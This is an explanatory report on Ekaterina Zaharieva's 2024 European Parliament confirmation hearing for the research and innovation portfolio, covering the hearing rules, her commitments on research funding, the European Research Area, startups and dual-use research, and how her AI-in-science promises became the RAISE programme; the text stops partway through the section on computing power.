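# Ekaterina Zaharieva's 2024 European Parliament confirmation hearing on research, innovation and AI

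## The post, the hearing procedure and the programme she brought

Ekaterina Zaharieva is a Bulgarian lawyer and politician who became the European Union's Commissioner for Startups, Research and Innovation in late 2024. The European Commission is the EU's executive, which proposes EU laws and runs the EU budget. It has one member from each of the 27 member states, who together form the College of Commissioners. Before a new College takes office, the European Parliament questions the nominees in public. Zaharieva's three-hour hearing took place on 5 November 2024, when she was a Commissioner-designate, a nominee whom Parliament has not yet approved. The Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who questioned her came from the committee on industry, research and energy (ITRE), which led the hearing, and the committee on culture and education (CULT), which attended by invitation.

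### A new post for a former foreign minister

Zaharieva came to the research portfolio from law and government. According to her official biography, the European Commission's *Ekaterina Zaharieva*, she practised as a lawyer from 2001 to 2003 and then spent six years as a director in Bulgaria's environment ministry. She was then deputy minister for regional development, secretary-general to the president, minister of regional development, justice minister and, from 2017 to 2021, foreign minister. In Science|Business' *Ekaterina Zaharieva announced as new research commissioner*, Robert-Jan Smits, once the Commission's top research official, described her as an experienced politician with "little experience in the field of science and innovation".

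In her written answers to the European Parliament's *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate* in October 2024, Zaharieva based her case on her management experience. She wrote that she had run large ministries and that the new job meant overseeing two large Commission departments, the directorate-general for research and innovation and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

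Earlier Commissions had research Commissioners, but none with startups in the title, as The Next Web's *The EU is getting its first ever commissioner for startups* (2024) pointed out. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen defined the job in a mission letter of 17 September 2024, a document of the European Commission (2024) that reads as a long list of tasks. Zaharieva was to expand two funding bodies. The European Research Council (ERC) pays for frontier research, which panels of scientists select for its excellence, and the European Innovation Council (EIC) backs high-risk innovation and invests in startups through a fund of its own. She was also to work on three laws:

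- a European Research Area Act (ERA Act), to let researchers, scientific knowledge and technology move freely between member states;
- a European Innovation Act, to simplify rules for young companies and ease their access to venture capital;
- an Advanced Materials Act, to carry new materials from research through to manufacturing.

Her brief also included strategies for startups, the life sciences, research infrastructure and the use of AI in science, as well as work on research security and "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Von der Leyen placed her under the guidance of the Executive Vice-President for industrial strategy and, on matters of tech sovereignty, the Executive Vice-President for that field.

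### How a confirmation hearing works

The EU treaties do not mention confirmation hearings. According to Russack's *Confirmation hearings and voting in the new Commission* (2024), Parliament derived them from its right to vote on the College as a whole, which it gained in the Maastricht Treaty, and first held them in 1994. Parliament still has no formal power to reject one nominee and keep the rest. But since 2004 it has used the threat of rejecting the whole College to get individual candidates replaced and portfolios changed, according to its research service's briefing *Confirmation hearings of the Commissioners-designate* (2024). Three nominees failed to win Parliament's approval in 2019 (Newsday, 2024).

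Parliament's legal affairs committee first examines each nominee's declaration of interests for financial conflicts. According to the European Parliament's *Timeline* of the 2024 hearings, a nominee can proceed only if the committee finds none. The committee raised no objection in Zaharieva's case.

Nominees then answer written questions. The detailed rules for 2024 are in the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament’s Rules of Procedure implementing the parliamentary reform ‘Parliament 2024’* (2024). Every nominee answers two common questions, one on general competence, European commitment and independence, and the other on managing the portfolio and working with Parliament. The lead committee adds five questions and each invited committee adds one, so Zaharieva received eight in total. The rules forbid sub-questions, but ITRE's fourth question to her contained seven separate questions,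 on topics from research infrastructure to academic freedom to the New European Bauhaus, an EU design initiative. Parliament publishes the answers before the hearing.

At the hearing, MEPs judge the nominee on those same three general criteria, as well as on knowledge of the portfolio and communication skills. According to the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Hearing of Ekaterina Zaharieva, Commissioner-designate* (2024), ITRE chair Borys Budka set out the timings at the start. Zaharieva had up to 15 minutes for an opening statement and five for a closing one, with four rounds of questions in between. In the first round, the coordinators, who speak for the eight political groups in the committee, each had one minute to ask a question, and she had two minutes to answer. Each could then ask a one-minute follow-up, and she had one minute to reply. The other three rounds allowed a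 one-minute question and a two-minute answer with no follow-up, so an MEP who got a vague answer had to rely on a colleague to press her on it in a later question.

The coordinators then meet in private with the chair, and the chairs of invited committees may join them. They decide whether the nominee is qualified to sit in the College and whether she is qualified for this particular job. Approval needs the support of coordinators who together represent at least two-thirds of the committee members who belong to political groups. If the nominee falls short, the coordinators may send more written questions, hold a second hearing of 90 minutes, or do both, but only once. If there is still no two-thirds majority, the full committee votes.

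The last step is a plenary vote. Under Rule 129, in the version published by the European Parliament (2025), all MEPs elect or reject the entire Commission by a majority of the votes cast, in a roll call that records each member's vote.

A nominee's promises during confirmation carry political weight but very little legal force. Parliament's rules provide for the lead committee to review the commitments every year, in its regular dialogue with the Commission, and Parliament records them for that purpose. The European Parliament's *Commitments made at the hearing of Ekaterina Zaharieva* (2025) runs to 11 pages. The review itself imposes no penalty, however. Russack reported that the Commission's own secretariat resists the practice of extracting commitments, and that Richard Corbett and colleagues judged most of those from the 2019 hearings "non-committal". Parliament also has stronger but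 less targeted instruments. European Parliament Think Tank (2024) listed parliamentary questions, committees of inquiry, the yearly sign-off on the Commission's spending and, most severe, a motion of censure. A censure would remove the whole Commission. As of October 2024 Parliament had never carried one, though the threat of one led Jacques Santer's Commission to resign in 1999. MEPs seem unlikely to censure the Commission over a late research law.

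A Commissioner cannot promise that a law will be passed. The College must first agree to the draft, and then Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, must agree to it too. This is much of the reason the phrase "I will work towards" appears so often in what follows.

### Three reports everyone cited

Zaharieva and the MEPs repeatedly referred to three reports from 2024. Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, wrote one on the future of the single market. He proposed a "fifth freedom" for research and knowledge, alongside the free movement of goods, services, people and capital, and von der Leyen used the phrase to describe the ERA Act. Mario Draghi, also a former Italian prime minister and a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote another on European competitiveness. Zaharieva drew on his report when she said that European companies often fail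 to get through the growth stage and that Europe is stuck in "middle technologies" rather than the most advanced ones.

The third report, on EU research funding, came from an expert group led by Manuel Heitor, a former Portuguese science minister. At the hearing, Christian Ehler, coordinator of the centre-right European People's Party, summed it up as a call for a larger budget and more decentralised, flexible governance.

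### The prepared programme

Zaharieva was able to set out a programme without interruption in her written answers and opening statement. Both are good evidence of what the incoming Commission meant to do, but much weaker evidence of how well she knew the field, because nominees have help. In the European Commission's mission letter, von der Leyen invited her to contact her future departments to prepare for the hearing. The written answers stay close to that letter, and one sentence, which calls for Europe's "competitive edge" to rest increasingly on research and innovation, appears word for word in both.

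Zaharieva's answers also included four things that are not in the mission letter: a spending target for research, a plan for women in science, a successor to the current research programme, and the 28th regime, an optional EU-wide legal status for companies that would exist beside the 27 national ones. She linked the promise of more research money to von der Leyen's political guidelines for the whole Commission, so these additions may not have been her own ideas either.

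The EU funds research mainly through multi-year framework programmes. Horizon 2020 ran from 2014 to 2020, Horizon Europe runs from 2021 to 2027, and the tenth programme (FP10) is due to start in 2028. Horizon Europe has three main parts, called pillars. Pillar I covers basic science and contains the ERC. Pillar II, the largest, pays for collaborative projects in which universities, companies and others from several countries work on set themes. Pillar III covers innovation and contains the EIC and the European Institute of Innovation and Technology, whose networks link universities, research institutes and industry.

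**The European Research Area.** Zaharieva put the ERA Act first. It was meant to support a target of raising combined public and private spending on research and development to 3% of GDP, from what she said was 2.3%. In her written answers, she put the investment gap that Draghi had identified at more than €120 billion a year. That is consistent with the 3% target, since the missing 0.7% of an EU economy of roughly €17 trillion is about €120 billion. Horizon Europe spends less than €14 billion a year, so doubling it would close perhaps a ninth of the gap.

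She also put the national and regional share of Europe's public research money at 90%, nine times that of Horizon Europe. Whether the EU reaches 3% therefore depends overwhelmingly on decisions that a research Commissioner does not take. She proposed coordinating governments through "commonly agreed national trajectories" towards the target, with different starting points and monitoring through the European Semester, the EU's yearly review of national economic policies. Such trajectories would put some pressure on finance ministers but could not compel them. The more concrete parts of the act, as she outlined it to the European Parliament in writing, were minimum standards for research careers and working conditions, and a protection for the freedom of scientific research, which Parliament had requested in January 2024. Separately, she promised to enlarge the ERC and safeguard its autonomy.

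**Startups.** Zaharieva named two obstacles for young companies, access to capital and red tape. To improve access to capital, she mainly proposed a bigger EIC. She said it could fund only 8% of the excellent projects submitted to it, and that its investment fund drew in more than four euros of other money for each euro it invested. She also planned to bring in more private money alongside the EIC's through a network of "trusted investors" and closer work with the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender. To cut red tape, she proposed the Innovation Act, including regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies test new products under supervision with some rules relaxed, and public purchasing aimed at innovative products.

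She also told MEPs in her opening statement that Europe needed a 28th regime. According to her written answers, the Commissioner for Democracy, Justice and the Rule of Law would be responsible for developing it, and she would "liaise" with that Commissioner. The firmest dates in this part of her programme were for smaller items, such as a startup forum in the first half of 2025.

On key technologies, she argued for concentrating research on fields where Europe could still build a global lead, and cited the joint effort on COVID vaccines as proof that this can work. She promised a life sciences strategy in 2025, the Advanced Materials Act, a strategy for AI in science and help in setting up a European AI research council. Her list included green technology, biotech and "productivity-enhancing digital tech", which alone cover a great deal of applied research, and she did not say what would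 get less.

**Women in research.** Zaharieva said that more women than men graduate, yet women hold only one in four of the highest academic positions, which she attributed to structural barriers, not a lack of talent. She promised an action plan covering both research and startups, and said she would push for 50% women on all Horizon-related boards, expert groups and evaluation committees. The Commission can largely achieve that 50% share itself, which makes it one of the easier commitments in the programme to check. She also wanted to strengthen the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, EU grants for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, which she credited with attracting women. She promised a youth dialogue within her first 100 days, as von der Leyen had asked every Commissioner to do.

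**The next framework programme.** Zaharieva based her case for a larger FP10 on the returns from its predecessors. In her opening statement she said that Horizon 2020 "returned between 5 and 11 euros for each euro invested". In her written answers, she said more carefully that each euro "is expected to generate" that much in benefits by 2040. The written version is more reliable, because the figure is a projection of benefits to the economy and society over two decades, most of which still lay ahead when she spoke. Her estimate that Horizon Europe will have a long-term impact of €800 to 900 billion is also a forecast.

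She also wanted the new programme to be simpler, with less duplicate reporting and more use of lump sums, which are fixed amounts that a project receives without having to account for each cost. For the "widening" countries, the member states that win a low share of EU research funding and get special support, she claimed recent progress but said that much more was needed. She reminded their governments that EU measures would not succeed without strong national spending. She promised the European Parliament that she would do her utmost to increase the programme's budget, but neither text contains a figure.

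## What questioning added on research money, the European Research Area and startups

Zaharieva made few new promises with a date or a number during four rounds of questions. According to the European Parliament's verbatim record, she was firmest on procedures and timetables. She gave a direction for the size of the research budget but no figure. She also left quite a few questions unanswered, partly because many MEPs asked three or four in their one minute.

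### Research money

Ehler, who spoke first, cited a minimum of €200 billion for FP10, roughly double Horizon Europe's €95 billion. He asked how she would secure that sum, the programme's independence and a bigger role for experts in running it. Zaharieva promised to "fight for an independent and increased Framework Programme" but gave no figure. She was more specific about governance, saying that Pillars II and III should copy the ERC's decentralised model. That went beyond her written answers, although Science|Business' *Research commissioner-designate breezes through soft Brussels grilling* (2024) noted that she did not mention the Heitor group's proposal for an independent council to steer collaborative research.

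She also told Dan Nica, the Romanian coordinator of the Socialists and Democrats, that Pillar II in practice had more than 15 priorities, which amounted to having none. She promised a more focused programme, but again did not say what she would drop.

Zaharieva was most candid about money when Ville Niinistö of the Greens asked for a guarantee that research funds would not be diverted to short-term needs. She replied that the current programme already had a ring-fenced budget and that governments had cut it anyway. She recalled a loss of €2.1 billion in the mid-term revision of the EU budget, and said that the Council had cut another €1 billion from the Commission's latest annual proposal. She planned to visit finance ministers and persuade them to stop treating the programme as a "savings account". Her answer is probably realistic, but it weakens her promise to Ehler, because if ring-fencing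 does not stop the Council, a legally independent FP10 would be exposed to the same cuts. Raffaele Stancanelli asked how research money would be protected alongside a new competitiveness fund, but she did not answer that part of his question.

Niinistö asked Zaharieva to keep or raise the target of spending 35% of Horizon Europe on climate action, and she clearly committed to 35%. She said the programme had more or less reached that level already, so the commitment required little change to it, and she did not say whether it also covered FP10. Biodiversity spending was at 8.7%, but she thought the programme could still reach its 10% target by its end. The 2025 work programme set aside 35% for climate and 8.8% for biodiversity, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU invests €7.3 billion from Horizon Europe to enhance its competitiveness*.

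Niinistö had also suggested a new target of 4% of GDP for research spending by 2030. Agence Europe's *Ekaterina Zaharieva announces a ‘simplification shock’ for researchers and start-ups* reported the 4% target as Zaharieva's own next step, but in the verbatim record she talks only about the existing 3% target, which governments had first agreed 22 years earlier.

Ivars Ijabs, a Latvian liberal, pointed out that research spending in some member states had fallen since the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine. Zaharieva said she would get member states to meet the spending target "really by dialogue", adding, "I don't have other tools." She also pointed to the European Semester, in which she wanted research spending and reforms to feature more strongly.

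Governments are in any case only a small part of the shortfall. Hildegard Bentele, a German member of the European People's Party, asked why European companies had barely raised their research spending despite years of public-private partnerships. Zaharieva replied with figures for the EU and the United States, which give the following breakdown as shares of GDP:

| | EU | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
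| All research spending | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.3 points |
| Private spending | 1.3% | 2.4% | 1.1 points |
| Everything else | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.2 points |

Private spending accounts for 1.1 of the 1.3 points, or about 85% of the gap. Those 1.1 points equal close to €190 billion a year, more than 13 times what Horizon Europe spends. The last row is also hard to reconcile with her earlier remark to Nica that Europe does "even a bit better" than the United States and China on public funding. "Everything else" includes charities and other non-government sources, so it is not an exact measure of public money, but it shows no European lead over the United States.

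She offered general directions for closing the gap in private research investment, but no targets. She told Niinistö that EU funds should carry more of the risk for investors, for instance through guarantees. She told Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European People's Party, that Pillar II was complicated to run and lacked an effective way to measure what industry contributes. The European Commission's 2025 interim evaluation of Horizon Europe found much the same problem in how partnerships are monitored. Until the Commission fixes it, nobody can say with much confidence whether the partnerships make companies spend more or just subsidise research they would have done anyway.

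### Applications and evaluation

Nica complained that applicants had to produce 31 documents. Zaharieva called this "absolutely unnecessary" and proposed that applicants first describe only the project, then supply the remaining documents if it was approved. She told Morten Løkkegaard, the liberal coordinator, that she would start a pilot in 2025 and that it would cut the time small companies need by at least half. Her written answers had promised simpler and faster access to funding in general, but not this pilot.

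It would cut preparation time, which is a small part of the wait. Zaharieva said that the EIC takes 238 days from the application deadline to a signed contract, and that a simple application takes more than 35 working days to prepare. Thirty-five working days is 49 calendar days, so the whole process takes about 287 days. She rounded this up to "one year", and Science|Business reported it as nearly 12 months. Halving the preparation time would save about 25 days, less than a tenth of the total.

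The Commission and its agencies control the other 238 days. Zaharieva called them "clearly too much" but did not say what would be acceptable. They are within the programme's legal target of 245 days and close to the Horizon Europe average of 240, according to the European Commission's evaluation. To shorten the wait noticeably, she would have to speed up the evaluation of proposals and the preparation of contracts, and a second phase could well lengthen both.

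Two phases make more sense as a way to save work for people who will be rejected, because a short first phase would spare most applicants the bulk of the effort. In the same evaluation, the median applicant to the EIC Accelerator, the programme's main scheme for startups and small companies, spent 36 to 45 person-days on a proposal, and about a quarter spent more than 65. Across the whole programme, 44% of applicants thought the effort was disproportionate to their chance of success.

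But a two-phase process may also attract more applications. YERUN, a network of young European research universities, said after the hearing that it favoured two-phase applications but that they bring a "highly increased number of applications in the first phase". If the first phase took half the work of a full application and twice as many people applied, applicants would spend as much effort in total as before, even without counting the finalists' further work. With the same number of grants, each applicant's chance would halve. Science|Business (2025) reported that proposals had jumped by as much as 80% in some 2025 calls and that the success rate stood at 12%, on incomplete data. Those figures do not separate two-phase calls from the rest, so they do not test YERUN's warning.

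Two-stage calls, in which applicants first send a short proposal, were already in use before the hearing. The European Commission counted 17 in the 2023–2024 work programme.

Nica also complained that evaluators care more about who is applying than about the project, and that this puts countries such as Romania, Bulgaria and Greece at a disadvantage. He said each of the ten biggest recipients had won more than all of Romania. Science|Business (2024) found a similar imbalance. One Belgian university, KU Leuven, had received €264 million, about as much as all Romanian organisations together, and France's national research centre had received more than all of Poland. This does not prove bias, since large institutions also submit more proposals and employ more researchers.

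Zaharieva said she favoured continuing "blind" evaluation, in which the evaluators do not know who the applicants are, but gave no date or scale for it. The Commission had already tried it in the first stage of 16 of those 17 two-stage calls. Widening countries' share of participants fell from 21.2% before the first stage to 20.5% after it, compared with a fall from 19.1% to 17.3% in ordinary evaluations. The results are encouraging for Nica's side, but the Commission did not assign proposals to the two methods at random, so other differences between the calls may explain them. The Commission also did not examine who finally got the money in the pilot.

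Sofie Eriksson, a Swedish Social Democrat, asked how researchers could spend less time on administration. Zaharieva again proposed the two phases, along with lump sums, though she admitted that large universities and research organisations liked lump sums less than individual researchers did. She told another MEP that beneficiaries' administrative costs were 12 to 20%, based on what she called preliminary data. The published evaluation gives a lower figure of 9 to 12% of project costs.

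### The European Research Area

Under questioning, Zaharieva gave a date for the ERA Act and a firmer legal commitment. Her written answers had given no date for the act. When Bruno Gonçalves, a Portuguese Socialist, asked about young people emigrating, she said of the act: "Hopefully it will be proposed in 2026, at the latest." This was a hoped-for date for the proposal, not for the act's adoption.

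Zaharieva's written promise on freedom of research could have meant little more than a statement of principle. Jüri Ratas, a former Estonian prime minister, asked her to confirm that she would propose legislation in line with Parliament's resolution, binding across the Union and on the EU's own institutions, and she said yes. She also said that indices of academic freedom had shown worrying trends in Europe since 2008. She did not say how a researcher could enforce the new right, and governments are most likely to resist that part of the law.

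Zaharieva had already made her pledge on careers, and the questioning mostly showed its limits. Carlo Ciccioli, an Italian conservative, asked how the act would help talented people stay in their home regions when EU research policy mainly encourages them to move. Zaharieva said it would be "naive" to expect equal pay across the member states because their economies differ so much. She offered minimum standards, especially for young researchers and women, and mentioned better salaries, conditions and contracts. But she set no pay floor and did not say whether the standards would bind universities. A minimum that Bulgaria can afford may do little to stop a Bulgarian researcher from leaving for Germany.

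Zaharieva agreed to some proposals without committing to anything that anyone could later check. João Oliveira, a Portuguese member of The Left, said her policies favoured large companies and widened the differences between countries. As alternatives, he proposed giving priority to countries that lag in science, supporting public research networks, and improving careers for scientists in less developed regions. She said she was ready to support all of these and did not know what else to add.

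### Startups

Tsvetelina Penkova, a Bulgarian Socialist, asked how far the Commission had got in defining a startup. Zaharieva said that the Commission could not settle which companies the 28th regime would cover without a legal definition, and that people in the sector had very different ideas about the definition. She planned to rely on data from the Joint Research Centre, which had begun to estimate how many companies various options would affect.

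She told Løkkegaard that she and the justice Commissioner would propose the framework of the 28th regime in 2025, which was firmer than her written promise to "liaise". She told another coordinator that the European Innovation Act would contain the first legal definition of a startup, but gave no date for the act. The 28th regime would therefore need its own definition or have to wait for the act. She wanted to hold the startup forum before either proposal, and moved it up from the first half of 2025 to "maybe" January or February.

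João Cotrim de Figueiredo, a Portuguese liberal, doubted that the regime would come into force before 2030 at its current pace. Zaharieva agreed that it would not be easy and said, "Maybe we will start with enhanced cooperation". This treaty procedure allows nine or more member states to adopt a law that applies only to them. Agence Europe went further, writing that the regime would "undoubtedly" require it. A version that covered only nine or fifteen countries would leave companies with the national rules of all the others.

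Zaharieva's clearest idea on the EIC was to give its programme managers more freedom. Angelika Niebler, a German member of the European People's Party, asked what form a reform would take. Zaharieva wanted an approach modelled on ARPA, the family of American research agencies in which expert managers choose projects and drop those that fail. She said the EIC's managers should be able to decide where and how to invest, and also to stop. Agence Europe attributed this point to the ERC, but the verbatim record clearly shows that she meant the EIC. The difference matters because a power to cut off slow projects would be poorly suited to the ERC's frontier research.

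She also said that a new €300 million scheme would raise the EIC's maximum investment in a company from €15 million to €30 million. She promised Thomas Pellerin-Carlin, a French Socialist, an honest assessment of what had and had not worked at the EIC, with improvements before the current programme ends.

Zaharieva's plainest refusal on startups came when Damian Boeselager, a German Green, asked her to reserve 10% of public procurement for them. "I'm not able to commit", she said, first because the EU had no legal definition of a startup. She added that purchases linked to innovation made up only 0.05% of public procurement in Europe, so a 10% quota would have been a very large jump. She preferred to change the procurement rules first. She did not answer his questions about hiring across borders, startup visas and getting institutional investors into venture capital.

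### Contested points

Per Clausen, the Danish coordinator of The Left, asked how she would keep Horizon Europe money away from Israeli organisations that contribute to violations of international law. Zaharieva said that the programme would continue to fund Israeli researchers, that no project with Israeli participants financed defence research, and that excluding people by nationality would be discrimination. The Commission could recover money or end a participation if the rules were breached. Clausen then named a drone project, Skylord, whose results he said the Israeli military was using, but she did not respond to that example. Her assurance about defence research covered a project's purpose when the EU funds it, not the later use of its results that Clausen was asking about.

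Dual-use research raised the same difficulty. Benedetta Scuderi, an Italian Green, wanted a commitment not to open FP10 to the military. Zaharieva guaranteed only that Horizon Europe would remain civilian and that the separate European Defence Fund would continue. For FP10 she left open the option of dual-use research, citing the Heitor group's view that the line between civilian and military research is artificial. She said most universities wanted to keep the current rule, while industry and some governments wanted to change it. Another MEP later asked what would prevent abuse of such technologies. She replied that it would depend on the researchers, who own the rights to their inventions. This offers little protection, since owners can sell or license those rights.

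András Gyürk, a Hungarian member of the Patriots group, asked Zaharieva when she would end the exclusion of 21 Hungarian universities from Horizon Europe funding, which the EU had imposed over rule-of-law concerns. He said Hungary had submitted a legislative proposal to the Commission a year earlier and was still waiting for a response. Zaharieva said everyone had an interest in welcoming the universities back and that they could still join projects without EU money, using a Hungarian guarantee fund. The EU could lift the measures once Hungary notified new remedies. She gave no date and did not mention the proposal Gyürk had raised.

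Matthias Ecke, a German Social Democrat, gave up his own question to ask again about the research missions, five EU programmes with public goals such as climate-neutral cities and beating cancer. Pellerin-Carlin and Eriksson had both asked about them, but Zaharieva had not answered. This time she said that some Commission departments were not engaged enough, that the missions had failed to attract money from outside Horizon Europe, and that too few citizens were involved. She suggested that individual Commissioners might act as "patrons". She did not answer Ecke's other question, whether she would invest more in the missions.

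The only direct attack on her competence came from Filip Turek, a Czech member of the Patriots group. He called her nomination "deeply troubling" and said that Europe needed someone with first-hand knowledge of technology, not a diplomat to manage paperwork. Kroet's *EU's first start-up commissioner approved, promising to promote investment* includes the quotation "We don't need another diplomat", but that line is not in the verbatim record. Zaharieva conceded that she was not a scientist. She listed her posts in government, from ministry expert to deputy prime minister, and said that she would rely on the Commission's specialists, stakeholders and the MEPs in the room. She did not answer Turek's two questions, which were how she would ensure that technical feasibility decided research funding and how she would protect traditional industrial jobs.

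## What she said about AI in science, and what followed

AI took up only a few minutes of the three-hour hearing. Most of Zaharieva's AI policy was in her prepared texts, and only one MEP asked a question mainly about AI. The Commission has since turned her outline into a small funded programme, but by late 2026 the plan for its largest source of computing power had stalled.

### The plan she brought

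In her prepared texts, Zaharieva promised a strategy for AI in science and a European AI Research Council. In her written answers to the European Parliament, she called the council a "key implementing element" of the strategy. It would pool resources, encourage public and private organisations to work together, and help Europe reach the "critical mass" needed to keep its scientific edge. It would complement the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. The ERC and the EIC would continue to fund AI research and AI companies in parallel, and the Commission would consider their work when designing the council.

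She gave no budget, start date or legal form for it, and did not say whether it would award grants, as the ERC does, or only coordinate other organisations. She promised "extensive consultation" of stakeholders first, so the Commission had probably not decided these details.

In her opening statement she also made an economic argument, citing an estimate that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, would add €2 trillion to €4 trillion to industries "from pharmaceuticals to manufacturing". She did not name a source or a period, or say whether she meant Europe or the world. The figure is more likely to be worldwide, because for Europe alone it would equal roughly 12 to 24% of a year's economic output. It also covers industry in general, so it is a poor guide to what AI could do for research.

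She also made a more modest suggestion, telling Løkkegaard that the Commission should use AI to help small firms find funding, because the EU has so many research and innovation funds that firms struggle to identify the right one. Her written answers had already mentioned AI among the digital tools that could inform and support applicants. The idea seems feasible, but a better search tool would not shorten the application or the months of evaluation that follow.

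### One question on AI

Alexandra Geese, a German Green, asked the only question mainly about AI, in the final round. She said von der Leyen had committed €100 billion to a European AI initiative modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. Her one minute covered at least five points, and the European Parliament's verbatim record shows how few of them Zaharieva took up in her two:

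| Geese's point | Zaharieva's answer |
|---|---|
| The €100 billion initiative | Nothing on the sum or on CERN |
| Cooperation with the Executive Vice-President for tech sovereignty | They would work "very closely" |
| Large EIC investments in AI startups, through the European Innovation Act | None |
| Less dependence on foreign technology | Nothing direct, only a general plan to pool European resources |
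| The energy that AI uses | None |

Zaharieva could not have promised €100 billion herself, since that is more than the whole of Horizon Europe. But she could have told Geese whether the research council was meant to be the CERN-like initiative or something separate. Geese's question about energy was also a fair one for a research Commissioner. Geese had argued that large language models were incompatible with the EU's climate goals and that data centres would compete with industry for power, and she asked what Zaharieva would do to support the more sustainable computing that Europe was already good at.

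Zaharieva spent most of her time explaining the council. She said many MEPs had asked her what it would do, presumably in the meetings she held before the hearing. Europe needs funding, computing power, data and skills to develop AI, she said, and no member state has all four alone, so the council would pool them. This explanation was clearer than anything in her written answers. She also promised to consult scientists on a joint roadmap and to commission a study of the options for putting the plan into practice, but set no deadline for either.

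One other MEP, the Spanish Socialist Lina Gálvez, mentioned AI in passing while asking about gender equality plans. She welcomed what she called Zaharieva's commitment to "regulating" the use of AI in science, and said that AI was showing great possibilities but also worrying scientists. Zaharieva had actually promised to "increase and to guide" its use. She answered the question about gender equality plans but did not correct Gálvez or respond to the scientists' worries.

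Oihane Agirregoitia Martínez, a Spanish liberal MEP, asked about abuse of disruptive technologies, without mentioning AI. Zaharieva answered that the later use of an invention depends on the researchers who own the rights. This is a particularly weak safeguard for AI, because once developers publish a model for anyone to download, they have little practical control over what people do with it.

### The questions nobody asked

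Neither the MEPs nor Zaharieva raised the safety of advanced AI, such as how to keep very capable systems under control. They also did not mention the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law that regulates AI according to its risks.

One likely reason is that Henna Virkkunen, the Executive Vice-President for tech sovereignty, was to lead on AI policy, and MEPs could question her about the AI Act at her own hearing.

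But this explains only part of the silence. As the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) points out, the AI Act does not apply to systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It does apply to general-purpose products that scientists use. So for AI built specially for research, the conditions attached to research funding matter more than usual, and those were part of Zaharieva's portfolio.

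A year later, the European Commission treated the risks as part of its research policy. It cited one survey in which 81% of researchers had concerns about AI models, including their ethics, accuracy, security and lack of transparency. It also warned that advances in AI models for biology, and their dual-use potential, increase the risk of misuse and require special measures. This went well beyond the answer Zaharieva gave Agirregoitia Martínez. The Commission planned a hub at the Joint Research Centre to evaluate scientific AI models, in close contact with the AI Office, but not until 2027.

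### From a research council to RAISE

Zaharieva kept that promise eleven months after the hearing, when the Commission published its AI in science strategy on 8 October 2025. The centrepiece is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which the Commission describes as a "virtual institute" that will support both research on AI and the use of AI in other sciences. Virkkunen and Zaharieva launched its pilot phase at a summit in Copenhagen on 3 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025).

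RAISE appears to be what became of the European AI Research Council. The main text of the strategy never mentions the council by name, but it describes RAISE as pooling talent, computing power, data and research funding, almost exactly the four needs Zaharieva had listed for Geese. In its submission to the Commission's consultation, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, had also described RAISE as working "through the creation of a European AI Research Council". So the purpose survived, but in a looser form than the word "council" suggests. The ERC has its own budget and scientists who steer it, while RAISE started with a secretariat paid for by a Horizon Europe grant, and scientists were to have an advisory board.

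The Commission has also presented RAISE as its answer to the promise Geese quoted. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), from the EU's network for mobile researchers, calls it a virtual institute "envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'". The comparison is generous, since CERN has a site, its own machines and member states that pay for them every year, while RAISE links laboratories that already exist. The Centre for Future Generations, which had its own detailed proposal for a CERN for AI, thought a well-designed RAISE could supply the research hub, one part of such an institution.

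The Commission had planned to establish the advisory board by the end of 2025 but was still inviting scientists to apply until 4 September 2026, according to *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026) on era.gv.at, Austria's portal for European research policy. By then the Commission had already planned the pilot's calls for proposals, so the board will have more influence over what comes after the pilot than over the pilot itself.

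A more serious weakness is that countries had barely begun to pool resources. Zaharieva's case for the council was that no member state could manage alone, and national governments control most public research money. Yet in June 2026 two EU programmes, Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, were funding the pilot. The European Commission's timetable sets 2028 for building RAISE in partnership with member states and companies.

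### Measured against her four needs

RAISE's **funding** is small for its ambition. The pilot has €107 million in Horizon Europe grants, according to era.gv.at's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025), or €108 million, according to the strategy document. That is about a thousandth of the €100 billion Geese mentioned. Spread over two years, it adds less than a tenth a year to the roughly €700 million that Horizon Europe put into AI in science in 2025. The larger promise is to "seek to double" yearly Horizon spending on AI, which was €1.6 billion in 2025, and to do the same for AI in science by 2028. That depends on a budget that governments and Parliament had not yet agreed when the Commission made the promise.

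Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) listed the main planned calls:

- €32 million for laboratory automation;
- €30 million for foundation models, which are large AI models that researchers can adapt to many tasks, in fields such as materials science and climate change;
- €30 million for doctoral training;
- €28 million for networks of leading researchers in materials science, agriculture and environmental science.

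These add up to €120 million, so some of the amounts must be approximate or fall outside the pilot's official total.

Nathan Benaich, an AI investor who co-writes the yearly *State of AI* report, told Science|Business that EU investments in AI were "perpetually 10-100 times too small". He said that after three sessions on RAISE he still had "no idea what it is in concrete terms". AI investors stand to gain from more public spending on AI, but university leaders who liked the plan also wanted more money. Kurt Deketelaere of the League of European Research Universities called the strategy "quite visionary" and asked for timely and sustained funding. Jan Palmowski of the Guild of European Research-Intensive Universities accepted the small pilot but wanted a much larger budget for the full version.

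**Computing power** had the most funding and, by late 2026, the biggest problem. The EU had less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, against 75% for the United States and 15% for China, according to the strategy. The European Commission planned to help researchers through AI Factories, which are centres built around public supercomputers, and AI Gigafactories, which are much larger centres built with public and private money. It expected the AI Factories to more than triple the AI capacity of the EU's shared supercomputer network. Selected EU-funded projects would get priority there without a second scientific review. Horizon Europe would contribute up to €600 million to secure dedicated access to the Gigafactories for scientists and startups.

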